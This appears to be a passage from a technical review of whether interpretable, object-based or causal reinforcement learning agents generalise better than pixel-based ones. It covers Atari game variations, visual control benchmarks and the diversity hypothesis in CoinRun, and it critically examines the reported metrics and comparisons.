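The main comparison covers 17 games and 32 variations. Six algorithms learned from ordinary frames, including PPO, C51 and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The object-based agents included SCoBots, several agents that used OCCAM's masks, and a neural network that received a list of objects. The average scores below illustrate the range of results, with the original game first and the variation second.

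| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player recoloured | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 |

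SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, losing 20% of their human-normalised score. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. This is the best evidence from Atari that agents with readable decisions can also be more robust than pixel agents.

Most of that robustness was to changes in appearance. New colours generally had very little effect on object-based agents, as expected when the input contains no colours or the object detector ignores them. When the rules or the objects' behaviour changed, all the object-based agents usually lost much of their score. SCoBots did well in Freeway with stopped cars, but their scores fell to almost nothing in Frostbite and the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The masked agents in Blüml and colleagues' OCCAM experiments also failed when the ice stopped moving. With random repeats, their scores fell from 265–290 to below 30.

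SCoBots also played poorly in some of the original games. In Breakout, they scored 21, compared with PPO's 391. Recolouring the ball did not lower their score, but their score after the change was still lower than IMPALA's 76.

IMPALA still outscored expert human players on average across the variations, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people played. Its average stayed above theirs because it had started far ahead of them in some games. In Breakout, it lost three quarters of its score and was still about two and a half times as good as an expert. It also avoided the shortcut in Pong, where its score fell only from 9 to 6 against the lazy opponent, although it was not a very strong player to begin with.

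It is unclear why IMPALA was more robust than the other pixel agents. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues suggest in one place that the reason is its network, and in another that the reason is how it collects data and updates the policy. They are also inconsistent about whether PPO used the same kind of encoder. If it did, the encoder cannot explain why IMPALA was more robust than PPO.

### How large were the drops?

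Some of the reported drops depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. They first subtract the score of a random player, $R$, from the agent's score, $M$, in both versions of the game. The performance change is then

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

Performance change compares each player with its own earlier score, so it can make successful adaptation look like failure. PPO scored 13,525 in the original Kangaroo, mostly from an activity that the variation removes. If it had played the variation as well as people did, its score would have been 2,431 and its performance change −82%. It actually scored 0, so it did fail to adapt, but the formula would have shown a severe drop either way.

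The result for Bowling is odder, because IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when the researchers moved the pins, but the score for random play rose from 63 to 90. IMPALA scored below random play both times, and the gap grew, so the formula gives a change of −57%. Judging by the published scores, Bowling must be one of the 10 games in which IMPALA lost more than half its performance.

The results also depend on which variations are tested. For the 15 games in the human study, the researchers picked changes that made most agents do worse and that they expected people to handle. These games show that large failures exist, but not how common they are. Among the other variations, PPO did slightly better in Breakout when all the blocks were red, and DQN's score in Star Gunner quadrupled when some enemies stopped moving. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement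 Learning* (2025) avoids this selection in Breakout by testing agents on all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five block colours.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues also acknowledge that Atari games are stylised and may not resemble more realistic settings, that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, and that researchers could end up designing agents to pass these particular tests.

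### Rebuilding the games

HackAtari changes games by editing their memory, so it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders, whose positions are not stored there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. In these versions, researchers can move the ladders, replace the characters' images, change the rewards or turn a bonus into a penalty.

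JAXtari also runs much faster, because thousands of copies of a game can run on one graphics processor. A PPO agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour from pixels, or under 17 minutes from a list of objects. This speed makes it practical to vary the rules during training as well as testing, which could remove correlations such as the one in Pong.

In tests on 15 of the rewritten games, PPO agents performed worse under most of the changes, including simplifications and new images that left the rules unchanged. This suggests that the failures in HackAtari are not just side effects of editing memory. But the rewritten games are not exact copies, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean a failure to generalise. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and rewards separately.

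### Do relative positions make object-based agents more robust?

How an object list describes positions strongly affects robustness. Derstroff and colleagues replaced absolute coordinates with positions relative to the player and tested their agents on HackAtari variations of ten games. They also tested a shift of the whole scene, which changes every absolute coordinate but not the arrangement of the objects. The agents lost the following share of their scores.

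| Agent | HackAtari variations | Shifted scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, absolute positions | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | 1% |

Relative positions stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so the small drops in performance among agents that used them come from randomness in the games.

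In the HackAtari variations, relative positions brought object-based agents up to the level of agents with ordinary frames, but not clearly beyond it. The pixel agents lost only 7%, which is surprising given how badly they did in the earlier comparison. Part of the reason may be that Derstroff and colleagues measure the loss from the lowest possible score instead of from random play. In Boxing, where the lowest score is −100, a fall from 99 to −1 is a loss of about 50% by this method and 102% by the earlier formula. The two studies also averaged over different games, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

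Derstroff and colleagues also built a game called Tag, in which the agent has to catch one moving target and ignore others. A transformer trained with five distracting objects caught the target just as often with none or ten. It caught the target 22.4 times per episode when given positions relative to the player, 1.8 times with absolute positions, and only 0.7 times with positions relative to a randomly moving distractor. Someone therefore still has to know which object is important. All of these agents also received perfectly accurate object positions.

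### Agents that model cause and effect

In Pong, two objects move together but only one of them matters, a problem that neither masks nor relative positions directly address. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) argues that an agent needs to know which object's movement causes the other's. A world model predicts what will happen next in a game, and a causal one represents each influence separately. The paper introduces COMET, a tool intended to extract readable causal world models from the internal states of simulated games.

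A simplified model of Pong shows why this might help. Let $b_t$ be the height of the ball at step $t$, $v_t$ its vertical speed and $e_t$ the height of the opponent's paddle, which moves at speed $k$. Between bounces,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + v_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = e_t + k \cdot \text{sign}(b_t - e_t).$$

The ball influences the opponent's paddle through the second equation, but the paddle does not appear in the first. A lazy opponent changes the second equation to $e_{t+1} = e_t$ and leaves the first unchanged. An agent that uses the first equation to predict where the ball will arrive can therefore still return it.

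An agent with a correct model can still fail if it uses the model in the wrong way. A policy trained inside a perfect model of ordinary Pong can learn the same shortcut as before, because the simulated opponent follows the simulated ball. Planning avoids the shortcut more reliably, because a planner compares the predicted results of different actions before each move.

*PoE-World* (2025) plans with a readable model made of many small programs. With little training data, its agent did better than the alternatives in both original and altered versions of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The advantage was clearest when PPO had only 100,000 steps of experience, a hundredth of what the PPO agents had in the OCCAM experiments. PPO has barely learned to play by then, so the result is better evidence of fast learning than of robustness. PoE-World also needed short demonstrations of each game to build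 its model.

Other agents learn their world models from images. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces STICA, which separates each frame into objects, removes the static background and learns how each object moves. Its policy is also designed to account for causal relationships between objects.

An agent can play well even when its learned model of the game is inaccurate. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that practise inside a learned model, and finds a clear gap between how well they play Pong and how good their models are. The same gap is widespread across 26 Atari games. Training the models to reproduce the important parts of the image, such as the ball and paddles, more accurately improved new agents' play in four of the architectures.

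## Do methods that are not interpretable generalise as well?

Many researchers try to make agents robust using features that have no stated meaning. Comparing these agents with interpretable ones tests whether interpretability itself improves robustness. If both gain equally under the same conditions, interpretability is probably not the cause.

### Training on randomly altered images

The simplest opaque method is data augmentation, which alters the training images at random but leaves the task unchanged. Random overlay blends each image with an unrelated photograph. Random convolution passes each image through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes.

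SVEA, the usual opponent of the masking methods, uses altered images to train its critic. Let $\tilde{s}$ be an altered version of the image $s$, and let $y$ be the critic's training target, which SVEA calculates from unaltered images. In outline, SVEA reduces the sum

$$\big(Q(\phi(s),a)-y\big)^2+\big(Q(\phi(\tilde{s}),a)-y\big)^2.$$

Both images have the same target, so the critic can be accurate on both only if the alteration has little effect on its estimates, and this does not require the features to be interpretable.

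Agents trained this way become robust mainly to the kinds of change they encountered in training. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports SVEA's average scores with each alteration across five tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. When the colours changed, SVEA scored 895 with random convolution and 889 with random overlay. On video easy, it scored 687 with convolution and 848 with overlay.

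Augmentation also relies on human judgement. Someone who recolours training images at random has decided that colour is irrelevant, which would be a mistake with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Reusing the early layers of an image classifier

In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) gave their agent, PIE-G, visual knowledge from outside the training environment by using an encoder already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze the encoder's weights, took the output of the second of its four main layers, and trained the rest of the agent by reinforcement learning with augmented images. The encoder still updates the averages it uses to rescale its activations, which helps it adjust to a new scene.

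Yuan and colleagues reported that PIE-G improved on the best earlier method by an average of 55% on video hard. This is the mean of the gains on six tasks, which range from 2% for swinging up a pole to 127% for spinning an object with a robotic finger. Averaging the returns across tasks first gives 593 for PIE-G and 408 for SVEA, a gain of 45%. On video easy, PIE-G averaged 744 and SVEA 748, so there was no overall gain.

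The choice of layer made a large difference. On three tasks with changed colours, the average return was 720 with features from the first layer, 739 with the second, 699 with the third and 347 with the fourth. Early layers respond to details such as edges and corners, while the last layer is closest to the categories a person would name. The most abstract features therefore generalised worst, but this could be because the last layer also records positions much more coarsely.

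The choice of pretraining images also affected generalisation. On four video-hard tasks, PIE-G's average return was 592 with ImageNet and 426 with first-person videos of daily life, which was only slightly above SVEA's 413. Training the encoder further on the control task worsened generalisation, reducing the return for walking from 600 to 455.

### Pretrained features in model-based learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict what will happen next and uses its predictions to choose actions or improve its policy. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares frozen pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch in two such algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The ten simulated tasks had unfamiliar colours, shapes or arrangements of objects at test time.

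Agents that learned their encoders from scratch did better on average in the unfamiliar scenes than agents with pretrained encoders. This included encoders trained to estimate depth or divide a scene into segments, and encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves.

Poor reward prediction may be the reason. In a separate analysis of a pendulum task, the agents' errors in predicting reward correlated with performance at −0.66. For errors in predicting the next state, the correlation was only −0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Pretraining may discard details that matter little for describing a photograph but determine how much reward an agent earns.

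These results do not directly contradict PIE-G's. The model-based agents used the encoders' final outputs, whereas PIE-G used an early layer. They also trained on varied scenes, including 80% of the available colours and sizes in the control tasks, while PIE-G trained against one plain background. This variety may have given the encoders learned from scratch much of the robustness that pretraining would otherwise have provided.

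### Separating content from style

Wang, Lin and colleagues' own method, T2RD, splits an image's features into two vectors of 100 numbers each. One, $\mu$, is meant to hold the content that matters for the task, and the other, $\nu$, the style. The policy receives only $\mu$. A prime marks features from a randomly altered image, $z$ is the encoder's output for the original image, and $a$ is the action. Training reduces three errors:

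$$\lVert \mu'_t-\mu_t\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert d(\mu'_t,\nu_t)-z_t\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert P(\mu'_t,a_t)-\mu_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

1. The first error is small if altering the image leaves its content features unchanged.
2. For the second, a decoder $d$ rebuilds the original features from the altered image's content and the original's style. If style from the altered image has leaked into the content, the reconstruction gets worse.
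3. For the third, a network $P$ predicts the next content features from the current ones and the action. This is meant to favour information that is useful for control over details such as the agent's shadow.

Predicting the features of original images from altered ones was important to T2RD's performance. When Wang, Lin and colleagues made it predict the next altered image's features instead, its average score on two video-hard tasks fell from 779 to 564.

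Augmentation was at least as important. The following averages for T2RD cover three tasks.

| Augmentation | Colours changed | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Random overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| Equal mix of both | 935 | 928 | 818 |

T2RD assumes that style is irrelevant, so Wang, Lin and colleagues warn that it could discard crucial information in a task such as navigating by the texture of the ground. Hiding the riverbanks in River Raid carries the same risk, but the problem is harder to notice in advance with T2RD because nobody can tell what is missing by inspecting 100 unnamed numbers.

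### Adding noise to the features

Agents can also train on altered features instead of altered images. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) began by studying how an encoder's features change in an unfamiliar scene. They trained agents in a simple platform game, then changed the background or the agent's appearance, or added lookalike characters.

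Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the features vary most. In each test, the top ten directions from training accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the average features, measured by squared distance. The new scenes mostly moved the features further along directions in which they already varied during training.

Their method, latent space perturbation (LSP), adds noise along those directions while the agent trains:

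$$\hat{z}=z+\sum_i p_i\,\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;\varepsilon_i\,v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the features along it, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and $p_i$ sets the strength of the noise. With $p_i=0.9$, a direction with a standard deviation of 5 receives noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 receives only 0.09. The policy learns to act well even when the features shift as they would in an unfamiliar scene.

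LSP raised PPO's return in the changed scenes of the platform game by up to 20%. Adding ordinary noise to every feature made agents worse than adding none, which Zelezetsky and colleagues take as evidence that the direction of the noise matters. But the ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so it may have hurt performance because it was too strong. Comparing LSP with ordinary noise of the same total amount would separate the two explanations.

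A direction in LSP can mix the background colour with the agent's position, and the method doesn't require anyone to separate them. LSP is therefore fairly direct evidence that an agent can become more robust without interpretable features. The benefit was smaller when the researchers inverted all the colours or made several changes at once, because these changes moved the features in less familiar directions.

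### Keeping every patch

*Patch Policy* (2026) introduces a robot policy that keeps as much visual detail as possible, whereas a concept bottleneck limits what the policy receives. A frozen vision transformer divides each image into up to 256 patches, and the policy, which learns by imitation, receives a vector for every patch instead of one summary of the image. When processing a frame, the policy can combine information across that frame's patches and from earlier frames, but not from later ones.

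With the same encoder and type of policy, replacing the summary with patches raised the average number of cubes placed correctly from 0.23 to 1.68 out of 2. This result and the paper's headline improvement of 40% both come from tasks the policy trained on.

The gains were smaller in zero-shot tests. A real robot using the patch policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of 100 attempts, compared with 79% for an earlier policy that used a summary, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulated tests with varied objects and textures are more convincing because they used 5,000 episodes. In those tests, the patch policy's success rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for picking up objects, 3.5 points higher for opening doors and drawers, and 5.9 points higher for closing them.

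Compressing the patches also reduced performance. In a task where the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the block covered 69% of the target on average with 256 patches and 52% with 64. The test used familiar scenes, so it shows that the policy needed spatial detail to do the task but doesn't show whether that detail helps it generalise.

### Training on more varied tasks

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the training tasks instead of the agent. In their grid game, Banyan, the agent has to combine objects in the right order to make a goal object. The agent receives an exact description of every cell, including each object's colour, so its inputs are readable and contain no detection errors.

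The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks, then switched to a new set and measured the immediate change in the success rate:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{start}}(\text{new tasks}) - S_{\text{end}}(\text{old tasks}).$$

As the first set included more layouts, objects or recipe structures, $\Delta$ approached zero. In a second game, with continuous movement, the success rate fell by about 95 percentage points after training on one recipe and by about 50 after training on 1,000. The experiments do not involve images, but they show that agents with accurate, readable inputs can still generalise badly when their training has little variety, and that more variety can greatly reduce the drop in performance.

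More variety also lowered the success rate when agents kept learning. After ten successive sets of tasks, agents with 256 combinations of layout and recipe structure per set succeeded in 94% of attempts, while agents with 65,536 succeeded in 81%. The agents with more variety started each new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but then improved little.

### Interpretable and opaque methods under the same conditions

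SGQN, which uses saliency maps, is the main partly interpretable method that researchers have tested alongside these other methods. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' main comparison, SGQN had the highest average score on video hard, at 748, followed by T2RD at 703, PIE-G at 680 and SVEA at 470. When the colours changed, SGQN scored 845, the lowest of the four.

That comparison is not entirely fair. PIE-G's scores for the video backgrounds are identical to those in its original paper, so Wang, Lin and colleagues apparently copied them. PIE-G repeated each action a different number of times in most tasks, so 500,000 training steps may represent a different amount of experience. The methods also used different augmentation.

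In a second comparison, several methods use the same mix of overlay and convolution on two tasks, spinning an object and swinging up a pole.

| Method | Colours changed | Video easy | Video hard | Video hard, original augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 910 | 866 | 621 | 364 |
| SGQN | 862 | 832 | 671 | 683 |
| T2RD | 921 | 907 | 779 | 779 |

SGQN's lead over SVEA on video hard shrank from 319 points to 50 when both used the same augmentation, and SVEA did better in the other two settings. T2RD, whose features are opaque, did best in all three. This is the most closely matched comparison available of these methods, and it provides no evidence that SGQN's saliency maps are necessary for robustness. But it covers only two tasks, and T2RD's developers chose an augmentation mix that suited their own method.

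Zelezetsky and colleagues compared LSP with SGQN and eight other methods on Procgen games. LSP scored well above all nine in Bigfish and about the same as SGQN in Plunder. The comparison is rough because the researchers published these results only as curves and adjusted LSP's noise for each game.

SAM-G's results, however, suggest that interpretable features help generalisation, since adding its object masks to PIE-G improved the results on video hard. But the masks also relied on a person's choice of objects, which PIE-G alone did not use.

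Most other pairs of methods cannot be compared fairly. SCoBots and OCCAM have their best results in altered Atari games, and the papers on PIE-G, T2RD and LSP report no tests there. The nearest substitute is IMPALA, an opaque agent that did relatively well on HackAtari. Patch Policy and the slot-based robots both learned by imitation, but from different demonstrations and mostly on different tasks. The tests of T2RD and LSP also leave the rules unchanged, so they cannot show how either method would cope with a change in dynamics.

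### What else could explain the gains?

Interpretable agents usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways. Their features are readable, leave out much of the image, often come from a pretrained detector, and reflect someone's choice of what matters. Any of these differences could make an agent more robust.

#### Readability itself

A direct test would give two agents the same facts, one in readable form and one scrambled. Let $c$ be a list of object coordinates and $A$ a fixed random rotation. The second agent receives $Ac$, in which every number mixes all the coordinates. Nobody could read it, but it contains the same information and preserves the distances between situations. A network whose first layer has weights $W$ can undo the scrambling, because

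$$Wc=(WA^{\top})(Ac).$$

Scrambling should therefore matter less to a neural network than to a decision tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold.

Derstroff and colleagues compared absolute and relative coordinates in a related experiment. Both are easy to read, but relative coordinates made their agents far more robust. This shows that the form of the inputs can matter a great deal for reasons other than readability, although the experiment did not test scrambled features.

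#### Discarding information

An agent that never receives the background cannot depend on it, whether or not its remaining features are readable. Researchers could isolate this effect by restoring the discarded pixels while keeping the readable features. Blüml and colleagues did this in 2026 by giving agents both object channels and ordinary frames, and the channels still helped. Comparing these agents with agents given only the channels would show how much more removing the background helps.

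Discarding information indiscriminately does not seem to help, as Hüyük and colleagues found when they narrowed an encoder's output.

#### Knowledge from pretrained models

SAM-G benefits from its segmentation model's pretraining. A suitable control would give an opaque agent the same model's internal features instead of its masks. Chapin and colleagues ran a similar test in their robot experiments. Under new textures and lighting, agents using slots did better than agents using the DINOv2 patches from which the slots were derived, so DINOv2's pretraining cannot fully explain the gain. However, the slot network had extra training on photographs, so the two kinds of agent did not have identical pretraining.

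*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also suggests that knowledge from pre-training is not enough for good generalisation, at least for agents that learn a model of their environment.

#### Human choice of what matters

The easiest way to isolate the effect of human choice is to vary only which features people choose, keeping them equally readable. Derstroff and colleagues did this in their game of Tag, where agents did far better with positions relative to the player than with positions relative to a distracting object.

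Hüyük and colleagues tested human choice without readable features by removing the misleading colours from their mazes. This was enough for an ordinary image-based agent to generalise. Together, these experiments make human choice the best supported of the four explanations, although both used small, artificial games.

Human guidance does not always help, though. Wang, Lin and colleagues' comparison includes ViSaRL, which uses maps of the regions people consider important. On the four video-easy tasks with results for both methods, ViSaRL averaged 748 and SVEA 820.

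A good control for SAM-G would be to train an agent on images altered only outside the objects a person had chosen, then give it whole, unmasked images. An opaque agent would then benefit from the same human choice. The TLDA method comes close because it alters only pixels classed as irrelevant, but it selects them automatically by how strongly they affect the agent. It averaged 389 on video hard, below SVEA's 470, so the full test would still need a person to choose the objects.

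## Do agents become easier to interpret as they generalise better?

The opaque methods don't require anyone to understand an agent's features, but an agent that copes well with unfamiliar environments might develop understandable ones anyway. A feature that works in many places probably tracks something real, such as a coin or a wall. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article about CoinRun by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, proposes this idea and supplies most of the direct evidence for it.

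### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun with PPO for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. The interpretable features in its third convolutional layer detected objects, and each CoinRun level is a new random arrangement of the same few objects.

This match led the researchers to the diversity hypothesis, which is that an agent usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training environments vary enough at that level.

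The agent's other layers seem to fit this pattern. CoinRun has only a handful of small-scale visual patterns, and the early layers appear to have memorised the colours that identify them. In one frame, the critic briefly mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The game's strategy also follows a few fixed rules, and the later layers mix objects in ways that the researchers found hard to decipher.

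The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. If the training environments hardly vary, an agent can earn as much reward by memorising them as by learning general features, so training does not favour the general features.

Hilton and colleagues do not expect diversity always to produce interpretable features, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. For example, a game could have a million different backgrounds, but an agent that never uses the background would not need to represent it clearly. They still expect diversity to produce interpretable features very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what prevents agents from generalising.

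### Finding features through the critic

In CoinRun, the critic's estimate of future reward is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. Hilton and colleagues looked for features by working out which activations in the third layer raised or lowered this estimate, a process called attribution.

Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F(a)$ the critic's estimate, which the rest of the network calculates from them. The researchers used a method called integrated gradients, which raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

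$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the whole difference from the baseline. Suppose increasing one activation from 0 to 1 raises the estimate from 50% to 90%, but increasing it further has no effect. If its current value is 2, a method that measures only the effect of small changes would attribute nothing to it, while integrated gradients attributes the full 40 percentage points to it.

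This produces a number for each of the layer's 32 channels at every position in the image. To find patterns in these numbers, the researchers collected them from a few thousand frames in a matrix $M$, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $M$ as the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

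$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature direction, a combination of channels that tend to matter together. $W$ records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts before applying the method. Most of the directions were close to a single channel.

A person then names each direction by looking at the image patches that activate it most. The labels for one frame were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Some features respond to more than one thing, as in the last label. For example, a feature that detects coins also responds to the white square in the corner of the frame that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed.

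### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A plausible label can still be wrong, so Hilton and colleagues tested two of them by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle", they changed the weights of the next layer so that it effectively received

$$a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v,$$

which is the original activations with that direction removed. They made a second agent blind to left-moving enemies in the same way, then tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, according to what it hit.

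| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the effects expected from the labels and few others. The blinded agent also hit more right-moving enemies, probably because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed the network and observed the expected change in behaviour.

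However, the edit only partly blinded the agent to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in these failures that full blindness would. Repeating the procedure did not raise this share past roughly 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must also detect saws in ways the researchers had not found. An accurately labelled feature may therefore not be the only place where the network stores that information, and a list of interpretable features can leave out much of what the agent uses.

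### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the diversity hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number, and tested them on new levels. Two researchers then independently scored eight features from each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and its effect on the critic made sense.

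The completion rates below are averages of the two agents, and the interpretability scores are averages of the four pairings of agent and researcher.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
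| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the differences are not due to some agents failing to learn the game. The overall trend is also too large to dismiss as noise, since the lowest score at 10,000 levels is higher than every score at 3,000 levels or fewer.

Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of new levels rose by 11 points while the interpretability score fell slightly. That fall depends on one researcher's score of 52.5% for one of the 100-level agents, which the other researcher scored at 8.75%. Without the higher score, interpretability would have risen a little but remained very low.

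Agents trained on 3,000 levels already completed 90% of new levels, although only about a third of their features seemed interpretable. With 30,000 training levels, the interpretability score was 50 points higher, but completion was only 9 points higher. The difference looks smaller if one counts failures, because the failure rate fell from 10% to about 1%. Whether interpretability lags behind generalisation therefore depends partly on how generalisation is measured.

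Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and point out two flaws. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the critic's estimates rise more smoothly in an agent that has memorised its levels. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it.

Another problem with the scoring may be more serious. A feature lost credit if it made the critic respond to background objects, which should be irrelevant. But a feature that reliably detects one particular background object is easy to interpret, even though the agent shouldn't rely on it. By marking such features down, the researchers partly measured whether the agent used cues that would generalise, so some of the correlation between the two columns comes from the scoring method itself.

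### Why small training sets produce confusing features

A toy model from Anthropic suggests a mechanism for the "only if" half of the hypothesis. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Each number represents a feature of the input, and about 99.9% of them are zero in any one example.

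When trained on few examples, a network stored the examples themselves as the corners of a regular polygon in its two-dimensional hidden space. When trained on many, it stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. At dataset sizes in between, the arrangement was messier, and error on new examples rose before it fell.

Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, also found that networks with two hidden dimensions switched to general features once each feature had appeared in about 10 training examples. If something similar holds for agents, an object would have to appear in enough different situations before the agent represented it separately from those situations. The comparison is loose, though, because the toy networks got worse at handling new examples in the middle range of training set sizes, whereas the CoinRun agents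 improved with every increase in the number of levels.

The toy model also suggests that "interpretable" in the diversity hypothesis has to mean that a feature corresponds to something general in the game. The small-data networks looked confusing when Henighan and colleagues plotted the features, but simple when they plotted the training examples. Hilton and colleagues' 100-level agent may have been similar, because it seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level. Someone looking for memories of particular moments, instead of detectors for coins and saws, might have understood it quite well.

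In games with fixed scenes, general features are difficult to distinguish from memories. Plots of an Atari agent's features often show similar situations grouped together, but in these games similar situations also have similar pixels. For this reason, researchers studying semantic clustering, which looks for features grouped by meaning, have turned to Procgen. Its generated levels can show the same situation with different pixels, so finding these different images in one group is better evidence that the agent has learned something general. Testing the diversity hypothesis this way would also require comparing agents trained on different numbers of levels.

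### Diverse levels without clear features

Hilton and colleagues tried adding diversity at a lower level of abstraction, but this did not make the agent's features easier to visualise. They retrained the agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated images for its characters and objects, and also tried adding noise. They then used feature visualisation, which starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts it to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. This often produces recognisable shapes in image classifiers, but in the CoinRun agent it still produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer.

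They suggest that the agent could still succeed with simple visual tricks, such as recognising a few configurations of pixels, and that researchers may need to judge diversity relative to what the task requires. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if added diversity produces no interpretable features, one can always conclude that it was the wrong kind of diversity.

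The same difficulty arises with a later study of CoinRun. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the game's reward from two successive frames. The reward is 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The training data came from almost 10,000 recorded attempts by a trained agent. On frames held back from training, the two main networks had average squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

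Filan fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's activations, to test whether these networks represent the distance between the agent and the coin. Even when the coin was close to the agent and clearly visible, the best probes reduced the error only by about half, from 1.83 to between 0.86 and 0.88.

The networks also failed on unusual images:

| Image | Correct reward | Network trained for 15 passes | Network trained for 40 passes |
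|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the coin as usual | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Agent and coin moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Agent jumps up to a coin above it | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The same random pixels in both frames | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |

Filan concludes that the networks did not properly represent and use the distance to the coin, and sees this as a problem for the general view that networks learn features people can understand. The failures on edited images are convincing evidence, but the probes are less convincing because they average each channel over the whole image before making a prediction. A network could have one channel that marks the agent's location and another that marks the coin's, and the averages would not show how far apart they were. Filan also acknowledges that the network could represent some unusual function of the distance that the probes would miss.

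Filan's results do not directly contradict those of Hilton and colleagues, who found detectors for individual objects, not for relations between them. Filan's networks also predicted rewards rather than choosing actions, and the study did not vary the number of levels. A supporter of the diversity hypothesis could add that CoinRun's layouts vary but its coin is always at the end of the level, so training did little to encourage the networks to learn a general representation of distance.

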